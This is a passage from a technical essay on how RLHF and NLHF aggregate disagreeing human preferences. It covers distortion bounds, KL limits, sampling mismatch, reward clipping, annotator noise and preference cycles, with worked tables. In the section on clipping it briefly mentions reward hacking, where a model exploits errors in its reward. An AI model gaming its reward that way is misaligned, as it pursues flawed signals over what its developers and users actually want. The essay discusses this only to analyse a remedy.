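If each person supplies one comparison, even a large dataset shows only the average of q, not how q varies from person to person. The developer needs the average of δ, which depends on the whole distribution of q. The average of q can be below 1/2 while the average of δ is positive, in which case the worse response wins most comparisons.

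The same ambiguity applies to how preferences are distributed in the population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) constructs a population in which every possible ranking is equally common. Its pooled comparisons are indistinguishable from those of people who are indifferent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the rewards RLHF learns do not, in general, converge to average utilities as the data grow, even when people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average.

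### A population that defeats every method

To turn this ambiguity into a lower bound, Gölz and colleagues use one special response, a, and m − 1 others. A minority rates a at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority rates a at 0 and everything else at a small utility ε. The minority's share of the population is

(σ(βε) − 1/2) / (σ(βε) − 1/2 + C),

which makes a tie with each of the others. Those others also tie among themselves, because everyone is indifferent between them.

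Every label is therefore a fair coin flip. If each person supplies only one, nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest, no matter how many people take part. Any of the m responses could be the special one, and for at least one of them the method's probability of choosing it is no more than 1/m. When m is large, the method almost always returns one of the others. Its distortion is then close to the ratio of a's average utility to theirs, which is

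(σ(βε) − 1/2) / (εC).

As ε shrinks toward zero, σ(βε) − 1/2 approaches Tε and the ratio approaches T/C, which is D. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than D for every m, so the maximal lottery is optimal in this sense.

The next table works this out for β = 4.595 and large m.

| ε | Minority's share | Average utility of a | Average utility of each other response | Ratio | Difference |
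|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.34 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 18.7% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 2.30 | 0.106 |
| 0.4 | 42.5% | 0.425 | 0.230 | 1.85 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 49.2% | 0.492 | 0.406 | 1.21 | 0.086 |

The worst ratio and the worst loss occur in very different populations. With ε = 0.01, the ratio is nearly at its worst, but only because no response is worth much to the population as a whole. Failing to choose the best response lowers average utility by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.4, the ratio is smaller, but the loss is 15 times as large. A developer who compares methods by their worst-case ratio therefore gives the most weight to prompts where there is little average utility to gain.

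The small average loss can still matter for fairness. With ε = 0.01, if one of the other responses is chosen, 2.3 percent of people lose all their utility and everyone else gains 0.01. If the prompt is a question about a rare medical condition, the developer may well want to give those few people more weight than an average does. In that case the developer's objective isn't average utility, and a distortion bound doesn't measure how well a method meets that objective.

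Alipour and Goyal attribute the instability to a mismatch in the framework, in which voters compare responses by the difference in utility but distortion is a ratio of utilities. When both utilities are close to zero, one response can have many times the utility of another and still win only slightly more than half of the comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry assumption also limits the maximal lottery's absolute loss. At β = 4.595, every δ between −1 and 1 satisfies

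δ ≤ 1.64 · (σ(βδ) − 1/2) + 0.197.

Let δ be the amount by which a person prefers x* to a response drawn from the maximal lottery. On average, x* wins at most half of these comparisons, so the first term on the right averages zero or less. The regret, which is the average of δ, is therefore at most 0.197. The population with ε = 0.4 comes within 0.002 of this bound. The bound rises toward 0.5 as β grows.

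The claim that nothing beats the maximal lottery also depends on having many responses. With two candidates, a coin flip always achieves at least half of the best average utility, so its distortion is at most 2. At a β of 4.595, the maximal lottery's worst case is still 2.34, since response a could narrowly lose to the only other response. The worst-case ratio alone therefore favors the coin flip, which ignores the annotators. The coin would be a poor choice, because its distortion can still be 2 when everyone agrees on the better response, while the maximal lottery then picks that response every time.

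### What the bounds assume

The guarantees describe what happens once the win rates are known exactly. With n annotators who each label k pairs, Gölz and colleagues show that the maximal lottery can fall short of its guarantee by an amount whose leading term is of order

(1/β) · √( log(mn) / (n · min(1, k·μ_min²)) ),

where μ_min is the probability of drawing the rarest response. For 100 equally likely responses and one label per person, μ_min² is 1/10,000, so the developer needs far more than 10,000 annotators for a single prompt before the guarantee means much. Developers collect only a few labels on most prompts and rely on a reward or preference model to generalize from one prompt to another. The errors this introduces are outside the theory.

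Another assumption is that everyone has the same β. In practice, some annotators are presumably more careful than others, and careful annotators have more influence on pooled win rates than careless ones with the same utilities. The linearization argument still works if β varies within known limits, but it has to combine the steepest tangent with the shallowest chord. If β ranges from 2 to 8, the maximal lottery's guarantee becomes 5.25, compared with 4.00 if everyone had a β of 8. The guarantee weakens because a group that cares a lot but labels carelessly can lose to a group that cares little and labels carefully.

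The lower bound changes when each person labels two or more pairs. Suppose each person in the population with ε = 0.4 compares a with two of the other responses. If people's answers are independent once their utilities are fixed, 43 percent of them choose a both times. When any other response is compared with two of its equals, only 25 percent choose it both times. A method that tracks which labels came from the same person could therefore pick out a, even though all the win rates are one half. Borda and the maximal lottery use only pooled win rates, so extra labels per person do not improve their worst case.

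For two or more labels per person, Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound D only for methods that give a Condorcet loser, meaning a response that loses to every other by majority, a probability of at most 1/m. This sounds like a minimal requirement, and many respected voting rules meet it, including Borda and the maximal lottery. To apply it, they raise the majority's utilities slightly so that a narrowly loses every contest. When m is large, a method that meets the condition must then almost never choose a, even though a has the highest average utility in this population.

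Aiyer and Shao worked out how much developers would gain by asking the same person about the same pair many times. With k independent answers per person, developers can estimate the averages of q, q² and so on up to q^k, and each additional power narrows the range of possible values for the average of δ. To rank alternatives correctly by average utility, the number of repeats per person must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two alternatives' average utilities, and that many is also enough. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference separately and average the estimates. The number of repeats it needs grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², because forcing each estimate into the range from −1 to 1 biases it.

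These results require β to be known and each answer to be a fresh draw from the same probabilities. But people may remember their first answer. Gölz and colleagues allow for this by letting one person's answers be perfectly correlated, in which case repeating a question yields no new information. Existing datasets also contain few labels per person. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average.

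## Judging RLHF when the model must stay near its starting point

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward, so mistakes further down the ranking don't affect the result. With a limit, the trained model may be unable to give that response much probability, and it mostly has to choose among responses that the reference model already gives fairly often. The average utility it loses then depends on how well the fitted rewards rank those responses. Gölz and colleagues showed that this ranking can be badly wrong. Under a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, whereas without one it is at most 2D, or roughly β. NLHF's worst-case distortion is D with or without the limit.

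### What a KL limit allows

Gölz and colleagues prove that every KL penalty yields a policy that is also optimal under some cap. For RLHF, this policy gives each response x a probability proportional to

π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ),

where π_ref(x) is the reference model's probability of giving x, r(x) is the fitted reward, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The formula depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Gölz and colleagues name this as a major obstacle to proving an upper bound for RLHF under a limit.

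A KL limit still allows training to make rare responses much more likely. With a limit of 1, training can raise a response's probability from one in a million to about 9.5 percent. The limit guarantees that a response stays rare only if its starting probability is extremely small. Even a response that starts at 10^−86 can reach about 0.5 percent.

### When a third response hides the choice between two others

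The exponential bound comes from a population with two types of people and three kinds of response.

| | Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 10 / (10 + e^β) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | e^β / (10 + e^β) | 1/β | 0 | 1 |

At β = 4.595, the minority makes up 9.2 percent of the population. The average utility is 0.908 for c, 0.198 for a and 0.092 for b.

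Nearly all the comparisons involve c, because Gölz and colleagues include at least 4e^β interchangeable copies of it and make every response equally likely to appear. At β = 4.595 there are 396 copies, so when annotators see a or b, the other response is almost always a copy of c.

People in the majority pick a over c 2.7 percent of the time and b over c 1 percent. They clearly prefer a to b, but this barely affects how often they pick each over c, because the choice curve is very flat when one response is much better than the other. People in the minority pick b over c 99 percent of the time and a over c half the time, because they like neither a nor c. Overall, b wins 10 percent of its comparisons with c, and a wins 7 percent.

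The reward model therefore ranks b above a. Its rewards imply that b would win about 60 percent of direct comparisons with a, but b would win only 34 percent. No single set of rewards can match all three win rates, and the fitting process favors accuracy on the common pairs over accuracy on the rare one.

This error does harm only because the KL limit keeps the model from switching to c. The reference model gives a and b just under half the time each, and c almost never. Moving all the probability to a, or all of it to b, produces a KL divergence of about 0.69. The limit is 1, so it allows either move, but any permitted policy must still give c very rarely. RLHF chooses b, while the best permitted policy chooses a, so the distortion is close to e^β/(10β).

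| β | Minority's share | RLHF's distortion in this population | NLHF's worst case (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.595 | 9.2% | 2.15 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 2.4% | 6.7 | 3.01 |
| 8 | 0.33% | 37 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 220 | 5.00 |

The figure for β = 4.595 understates the possible distortion because the 10 in the population shares was chosen only to keep the proof simple. With enough copies of c, the reward model ranks b above a once the minority exceeds 3.3 percent. RLHF's distortion is then close to 6.4, more than the 4.69 it could reach without a KL limit.

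In the original population, the ratio becomes very large because b's average utility approaches zero, but the loss in average utility stays below 1/β. The loss can be much larger in other populations of the same kind. Suppose β is 4.595, the majority rates a at 0.5, and the minority makes up 15 percent of the population. The average utility is then 0.425 for a and 0.15 for b, yet b beats c slightly more often than a does. RLHF loses 0.275 in average utility on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas NLHF can't lose more than 0.197 in any population with this β.

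### Comparing each response only with its neighbor

The result for the three responses assumes that developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently. If they don't, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any β, even without a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of responses and three equally large groups of people. Everyone rates the first response 1/3. To construct the next response, they take the group that likes the current one best, lower its utility to zero, and raise the other two groups' utilities just enough for the new response to win a narrow majority of comparisons. The chain begins like this at β = 4.595:

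| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Wins against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |

Each response in the chain beats the one before it, but average utility keeps falling and eventually approaches zero. If almost every comparison is between neighbors, the fitted rewards rise along the chain and RLHF chooses the last response. The problem would already show in a direct comparison of the first and fourth responses, which the first wins 56 percent of the time, but annotators almost never see that pair.

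The decline is so slow that, at this β, a distortion of 10 requires a chain of more than 200 responses. The theorem therefore does little to predict the outcome for a developer with a handful of candidates. But a team that tests each new version of a model only against the previous one could get a majority for every update and still end up with a worse model than it started with.

### Why NLHF keeps its guarantee

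The bound D holds for NLHF in both cases. A symmetric zero-sum game has value zero, so the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy. In the first population, NLHF gives a almost all the probability because a beats b in 66 percent of direct comparisons.

The argument requires only that the set of permitted policies be closed and convex, so the bound also holds if developers measure distance from the reference model with something other than KL divergence, such as χ² divergence. If developers penalize distance instead of capping it, the policy NLHF returns still achieves at least 1/D of the best average utility among policies no farther from the reference model. Two methods trained with the same penalty can end up at different distances, so a fair comparison has to match their distances rather than their penalties.

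NLHF's protection depends on knowing the win rate for a against b. With 396 copies of c, only about one comparison in 79,000 is between a and b. With a realistic number of labels, a preference model would have to estimate that rate from comparisons with c, and might well make the same mistake as the reward model. Drawing more balanced pairs would help both methods.

### Mismatch as the cause

The population with three responses combines disagreement among users, a KL limit, and a large mismatch between the responses annotators see and those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues noted that their proof uses this mismatch, and they left open how RLHF performs without it.

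*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for RLHF with clipped rewards. The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their theorems are compatible. The 2026 paper measures mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the sampling distribution μ and under the reference model. In a regime the paper calls representative, the worst-case distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, the worst-case distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

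Because B is a logarithm, it grows slowly as the mismatch increases. If annotators see some response a hundred times as often as the reference model would give it, B is log 100, or about 4.6. A ten-thousandfold mismatch only doubles B to 9.2. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from mismatch as unavoidable but relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

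The exponential example uses an extreme reference model. The proof requires c to stay so rare after training that it adds almost nothing to average utility, even though nearly everyone loves it. At β = 4.595, this means the reference model's probability of giving c must be below 10^−86, which makes B at least 198. More generally, B exceeds 2e^β in this construction, so a distortion of order βB can still be exponential in β.

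RLHF's distortion can be much lower with a less extreme reference model. For the β = 10 population, the distortion drops from 220 to about 1.09 if the reference model gives c one time in 10,000 and the population, the faulty ranking of a and b, and the KL limit of 1 stay the same. RLHF and the best permitted policy then both raise the probability of c to about 15 percent and get most of their average utility from it, so choosing wrongly between a and b matters much less.

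Removing the mismatch altogether also corrects the ranking. If annotators saw each response as often as the reference model produces it, they would mostly compare a with b. The reward model would then score a higher, and RLHF would select it.

### What clipping does

Clipping replaces rewards above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling, and those below a chosen floor with the floor. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists it among existing remedies for reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. The reward appears in an exponent in the policy formula above, so one very large reward can use up much of the KL limit, and clipping bounds this effect.

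If the fitted gap between two rewards is larger than β, it must be partly an artifact, because a real difference in average utility can be at most β on the reward's scale. But clipping rewards can also erase real differences, since two responses above the ceiling get the same reward. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a similar problem with clipping the KL term, which makes training optimize a slightly different objective. More data does not remove that difference.

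Clipping alone would not correct RLHF's ranking of b above a in the exponential example. At β = 4.595, the fitted rewards for b and a are only about 2.2 and 2.6 below the reward for c, so a permitted range of width β would leave all three unchanged. A floor above the rewards for both b and a would make them tie, which discards the faulty comparison without correcting it. RLHF would then split its probability evenly between them, reducing the distortion from 2.15 to 1.36.

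### How far the result favors RLHF

The rate βB applies to a middle range of KL limits. Oko and colleagues prove tight upper and lower bounds for several ranges. Mismatch matters most between the two extremes, where the model can reach some responses but not others. Every method returns the reference model when the limit is zero, and if the limit is too loose to bind, RLHF with unclipped rewards keeps its bound of 2D however large the mismatch is.

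A rate of order βB leaves out a constant and logarithmic factors, so a developer couldn't quote it as a number. With β = 4.595 and a hundredfold mismatch, βB is about 21, but the actual worst case could be several times higher or lower. The formula also can't hold at B = 0, where it would give a distortion of zero; the separate result for matching distributions covers that case. The rate does show how the guarantee changes. Squaring the mismatch roughly doubles the worst case, whereas in the table above, raising β from 8 to 10 multiplies the distortion by six.

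When the distributions match, the hidden constant can't be 1, because the Borda lower bound from the setting without a KL limit still applies and is about twice D for large β. Oko and colleagues present their findings as theoretical support for using RLHF. The findings do show that disagreement among users is not enough on its own to make RLHF fail badly, but RLHF's guarantee is still weaker than NLHF's, which has an exact constant and needs no condition on the mismatch.

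Matching the distributions doesn't help if developers pair responses badly. In the chain of neighbors, every response except the two at the ends appears equally often, and the reference model gives every response the same probability. The largest log ratio is only about 0.7, yet RLHF's distortion has no limit. Developers therefore need to draw the two responses in each pair independently and from the right distribution.

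### Looking for the same fault in a real pipeline

The exponential lower bound on its own would have been a strong argument against RLHF, but it became less damaging once theorists identified the feature of the example that caused the loss. Developers can't change how much users disagree, but they can choose which responses annotators compare and can often measure how closely those responses match the reference model's output.

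If a developer generated the responses in the comparison data with a known model, the measurement is straightforward in principle. The developer computes each response's log probability under that model and under the reference model, then subtracts. An average difference is not enough because B has to cover every response. In the example, a single kind of response caused all the harm. Responses written by people or outside models are harder to handle because the developer may not know how likely they were to appear in the data.

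The difference also adds up over the length of a text. If the two models' log probabilities differ by 0.1 per token (a word or part of a word), the total for a 300-token response is 30, even though a reader might not notice any difference between the models. Differences in exact wording can therefore make B alarmingly large even when both models give the same kinds of answers equally often. Grouping responses by content before comparing frequencies would come closer to the problem in the example, where annotators kept seeing an answer that the model would hardly ever give. But the theorem doesn't cover that grouped measure, so a low value would be reassuring but not a guarantee.

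A developer who finds a large mismatch can collect new comparisons between pairs of responses that the reference model generates. In the example, a modest number of labels comparing a and b would show that most people prefer a, but the reward model would learn this only if those labels had enough weight relative to the many more comparisons with c.

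## Checking real preference data against the bound's conditions

The guarantees depend on the match between labeled responses and the reference model, on β, on how developers pair responses, and on what they do to the labels before training. The bounds for the two methods require different sets of these conditions.

| Condition | NLHF (at most D) | RLHF without a KL limit (at most 2D) |
|---|---|---|
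| An upper limit on β | Required | Required |
| Independent draws of the two responses | Not required | Required |
| Labeled responses resemble the reference model's | Not required | Not required, but important once there is a KL limit |
| Individual labels, not majority verdicts | Required | Required |
| No Condorcet cycles | Not required | Not required |

### Estimating β from repeated answers

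Suppose x wins 73 percent of its comparisons with y. This could mean that β times the utility gap is 1 for everyone, so each person picks x 73 percent of the time, or that 73 percent of people always pick x and the rest always pick y. Anonymous labels look the same in both cases, but asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person answers differently the second time | β is at least |
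|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks x 73% of the time | 39% | 39% | 1 |
| 79% of people pick x nine times in ten, and the rest pick y nine times in ten | 39% | 18% | 2.2 |
| 73% always pick x, and the rest always pick y | 39% | 0% | No finite value fits |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that subtracting the second rate from the first isolates lasting disagreement. If q is a person's probability of picking x, the difference equals twice the variance of q across people. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their preferences are fixed, and the paper tests the method only on synthetic data. Under its error bound, estimating the difference for a single pair of responses to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,500 people who answer twice, plus 14,000 single labels. Estimating an average over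 many pairs takes much less data.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person rarely judges the same item twice in widely used preference data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a small exception. Ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged them again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 73.9 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences were more stable, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

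Self-agreement and agreement between people have to be measured on the same items, so this 68 percent is not comparable with the 72.6 percent agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. Comparing them would imply that people disagree with themselves more often than with each other, which is impossible under the assumptions of the proof.

We can use self-agreement to estimate β times the utility gap. If a person picks the better answer with probability q each time, their two choices match with probability q² + (1 − q)². A match rate of 73.9 percent gives a q of about 0.85, so β times the utility gap is about 1.7. The value of β then depends on how large a gap people mean by "much better".

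| Assumed utility gap for "much better" | β | NLHF, at most | RLHF without a KL limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.82 | 3.31 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 3.41 | 6.82 |

Repeated answers give only a lower bound on β, because no utility gap can exceed 1. A guarantee needs an upper bound, and to get one, developers need pairs whose utility gap they know. The obvious choice is to compare an answer that is ideal for a person with one that is worthless to them. Gölz and colleagues assumed the 1 percent error rate behind their β of about 4.6 rather than measuring it. If annotators picked the worthless answer 3 times in 300, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would run from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, which would put β between 3.5 and 6.2 and D between 1.9 and 3.1.

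Even this test can mislead if some errors are slips. Someone who clicks at random on 2 percent of questions picks the worthless answer 1 percent of the time, even if their other choices contain no noise. Random clicks shrink the whole choice curve toward one half. This reduces both of the slopes whose ratio is D by the same factor, so D doesn't change. An annotator could therefore appear to have a β of 4.6 when the β that determines the bound is far higher. Developers can detect slips by checking whether errors keep getting rarer as the utility gap widens. If the error rate levels off well before the gap reaches 1, the remaining errors are probably slips.

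### When annotators do not share one β

The standard bounds give everyone the same β. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in two data sets for cases where one person had rated similar items. In PRISM, which collects ratings of chatbot responses, the items were near-duplicates, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of cases. One participant gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores differed by at least 15 points in 36 percent of cases, but many of the paired prompts differed in meaning, which could justify different scores. Among pairs with the same meaning, scores differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time.

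Inconsistent annotators also had different opinions. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless annotators do tend to hold different opinions, pooled labels favor the opinions of careful annotators, and developers have to use the weaker guarantee for a range of β values.

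AI judges can also be swayed by the order in which they see responses. In *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), three language models judged pairs of responses in both orders, and swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24 to 45 percent of pairs. A judge can make this error consistently, so testing whether it agrees with itself in a fixed order would not reveal the problem. Agreement between judges is no more reliable as a guide. *TaP* (2025) reports that AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, well above the rate for humans. A β estimated from their labels describes the AI judges and is weak evidence about the people who will use the model.

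### What agreement between annotators can show

Agreement rates between different people reflect both noise and lasting disagreement, so they cannot determine β, but they can show how contested the labels are. Jha analyzed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs on a scale that allowed ties. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1 percent of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time.

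Noise could produce that last figure even if experts and crowdworkers wanted the same things. Suppose all four people have the same preferences, pick the better response 80 percent of the time, and never call a tie. The two groups would then pick opposite winners in 11 percent of the pairs where each group is unanimous.

Another of Jha's results is harder to explain by noise. The two groups' majority verdicts differed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality (51 percent) as when they were close (48 percent). If everyone were making noisy judgments of one shared quality, disagreement should shrink as the gap widens. The evidence is only suggestive, because a better model doesn't always give the better answer.

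A distortion bound concerns the average utility of the population that supplied the labels. If experts label the data and the general public uses the model, a bound that is correct for the experts may not hold for the public.

### Where the compared responses came from

The first check is which model wrote the labeled responses. If the current reference model wrote them, their distribution matches the reference model's by design. If an earlier version did, the two distributions may have drifted apart, and responses from other models can differ from the reference model's in any direction. MultiPref's responses come from six models and PRISM's from 21, so a developer who trains a different model on either dataset should expect a mismatch. In that case, RLHF under a KL limit loses the guarantee of order β that holds for matching distributions, and its worst-case distortion grows with the mismatch.

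A close match also has a drawback, because annotators then see only what the model already tends to say. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models. On average, only 15 percent of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, although many of the people they surveyed in five countries preferred such responses. Asking one model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent. They used this approach to collect the 233,319 comparisons in their Community Alignment data set.

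It also means the responses in a set are not independent draws, since including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. RLHF's bound of 2D therefore no longer applies, though NLHF's bound still holds as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. A developer who knows how often each pair appears can restore the conditions for RLHF's bound by giving more weight to pairs that appear less often than they would under independent draws.

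Turning a choice among several responses into pairs can cause another problem. Suppose a person picks a favorite from four responses and the developer records that it beat the other three. A comparison between x and y then enters the data only if the person chose one of them. The win rate between x and y leaves out people who chose another response, so it no longer describes the whole population, and neither method's guarantee holds.

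### Chatbot Arena

The bounds for RLHF without a KL limit apply to Chatbot Arena's leaderboard only if the site draws the two models in each contest independently. Gölz and colleagues warn that the rankings are highly sensitive to which models are paired. This concerns them because the site picks new and highly ranked models more often.

With only three models, the ranking can already depend on how often each pair meets, even if voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose A wins 55 percent of its votes against B and 60 percent against C, while B wins 80 percent against C. If all pairs meet equally often, B comes first, with an average win rate of 62.5 percent to A's 57.5. If the site instead treats A and B as the front-runners and matches them against each other in 80 percent of contests, A comes first.

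The bound can still hold when the schedule is uneven, because independent draws can also favor some models over others. Contest counts provide a test of independence. If the draws are independent, then for any four models A, B, C and D, the number of A–B contests times the number of C–D contests should roughly equal the number of A–C contests times the number of B–D contests. A leaderboard that has run for a long time could fail this test even if its draws were independent on any given day, because models that were popular in the same month are often compared, while models from different periods rarely are.

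When the test fails, the top position carries no worst-case guarantee. Gölz and colleagues suggest studying whether the maximal lottery or Copeland would give more reliable rankings.

The choice of voters also matters. On MultiPref, replacing expert labels with crowd labels shifted win rates but left the ranking of six models unchanged. But Jha estimates that the same shift would change the position of at least one model on a ten-model leaderboard 86 percent of the time.

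### Majority verdicts in place of individual labels

Halpern and colleagues describe the practice of keeping only the majority preference on each pair of responses. This turns Borda into Copeland, because reward fitting matches each response's average win rate, and when every pairwise win rate is 0 or 1, that average depends only on how many majority contests the response wins.

In the example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, where five people rank colors, this makes blue the winner instead of red. Blue wins two majority contests, red wins one and green wins none. The change would lower average utility from 0.94 to 0.60 in population A and raise it from 0.14 to 0.60 in population B.

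Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend majority voting when there are several labels per comparison. They prove that, if every annotator ranks all the responses, the resulting method always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one and never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it. However, majority voting treats a contest won by 51 percent the same as one won by 99 percent. It therefore discards the margins, which under the Bradley–Terry model are the only information pooled labels contain about how strongly people feel.

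The Borda bound does not apply when verdicts are decided by majority vote. Alipour and Goyal's guarantee for Copeland can replace it, but only if the verdicts reflect true population majorities. Panels of three often get the majority wrong. If 55 percent of the population prefers x, a random panel of three sides with x only 57.5 percent of the time. Training on such verdicts produces a rule between Borda and Copeland that neither guarantee covers.

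NLHF's guarantee weakens too. With exact majority verdicts and no KL limit, its lottery still puts at least half its probability on responses that beat or tie the best response x*. Each of these responses has at least 1/D of x*'s average utility, so the bound goes from D to 2D. If there is a Condorcet winner, NLHF returns it either way and keeps the bound of D.

If one response wins every majority contest, no finite reward can match its perfect record, so its fitted reward keeps growing until regularization or early stopping limits it. In RLHF with a KL penalty, the size of a reward affects how far the policy moves, so the regularization and stopping point used to fit the reward partly determine what the model says.

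If several people labeled each pair but no pair has conflicting labels, that is a sign that disagreements were removed from the data set. Developers should also look for filters that remove weak preferences. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, uses only comparisons in which someone called one answer much better. Such a filter can help people with a lot at stake. With the 51 people who slightly prefer x and the 49 who strongly prefer y, it would probably keep only the comparisons from the 49. But the win rates would no longer describe the population, so neither method's bound would apply.

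### Cycles and near-ties

Xiao and colleagues give a reason to worry less about how RLHF differs from majority rule. They assume that exactly one person compares each pair of responses to a prompt, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1 without preprocessing. They prove that the reward model then ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. If the labels form a complete ranking without cycles, the reward model recovers that ranking.

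They consider the assumption realistic because a second label for every pair would roughly double the cost, but they do not measure how many data sets satisfy it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a source data set in which most comparisons have a single labeler. MultiPref, with four labels per pair, is a clear exception, as are the 2,582 sets of responses in Community Alignment that at least ten people judged.

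Where the assumption holds, the theorem identifies a winner among the labels, which may not be the winner in the population because the "majority" in each contest is one person. Suppose a response would win 60 percent of comparisons with each of three rivals. If three different people supply the labels, it wins all three contests only 22 percent of the time. If one person ranks all four responses, that person's favorite is the Condorcet winner. Reward models also learn from many similar prompts at once, which pools different people's labels again and presumably moves the result back toward Borda.

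There is little evidence on how often real preferences form cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but the voters in that study are metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and they rank models. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, so cycles had many chances to appear. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often people's judgments of responses form cycles.

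*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with three or more labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But the theorem assumes that labelers draw their rankings at random. In one of its two models, each response has a fixed weight that all labelers share, so the cycles come from having too few labelers, and with enough of them majority preferences would form a ranking without cycles. The theorem also counts cycles anywhere among the responses, including cycles among responses that all lose to a Condorcet winner.

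Small samples create the same illusion in real data. If three responses are equally good and a different odd-sized panel judges each pair, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten people per pair are too few to prevent such errors. When 60 percent of the population prefers x to y, a random group of ten favors y 17 percent of the time and ties another 20 percent. To establish a cycle, a developer needs to show that all three majorities are real, which takes roughly 400 labels per pair if the true win rate is 55 percent.

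A real cycle at the top of the ranking means that there is no Condorcet winner, so Xiao and colleagues' result no longer predicts what RLHF picks. The bounds D and 2D still hold, since both cover populations with cycles. They also hold when there are near-ties, and they matter most there, because all the win rates are exactly one half in the population where every method fails.

A method can lose a lot of utility even when preferences contain no cycles. A Condorcet winner in the population beats x* directly, so it has at least 1/D of x*'s average utility, but this guarantees little unless β is known to be small. The example of 51 people who slightly prefer x and 49 who strongly prefer y passes every test in this section except the one for β. It has only two responses, so it cannot contain a cycle, yet with β above 39, RLHF picks the Condorcet winner, x, at a distortion of 2.72.

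## Tightening the guarantee with structure or extra information

In the population where every method does badly, each comparison is equally likely to go either way. Labels that show clear winners rule out that population, but the guarantee D still allows for it. The guarantee can be tightened by covering only populations consistent with the labels or with what the developer knows about how people judge responses. Serving different groups differently and asking annotators for more than a single choice also help.

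### Counting only populations that fit the data

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer x to y and 40 percent prefer y. They answer without error, and each person's utilities for the two responses add up to 1. Their answers don't show how strongly they prefer one response. Someone who prefers x might rate it 1 and y 0, or might rate both about 0.5. A policy's distortion on these observed preferences is its largest possible ratio across all populations that fit them.

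| Policy | Worst population that fits | Best average utility | Policy's average utility | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | x's supporters are indifferent, y's care fully | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| Always y | y's supporters are indifferent, x's care fully | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| x 57% of the time, y 43% | Either of these | 0.70 or 0.80 | 0.47 or 0.54 | 1.48 |

The lottery has a distortion of 1.48 in both populations. Giving x more probability would raise the distortion in the first population, and giving it less would raise it in the second, so 1.48 is the best possible guarantee.

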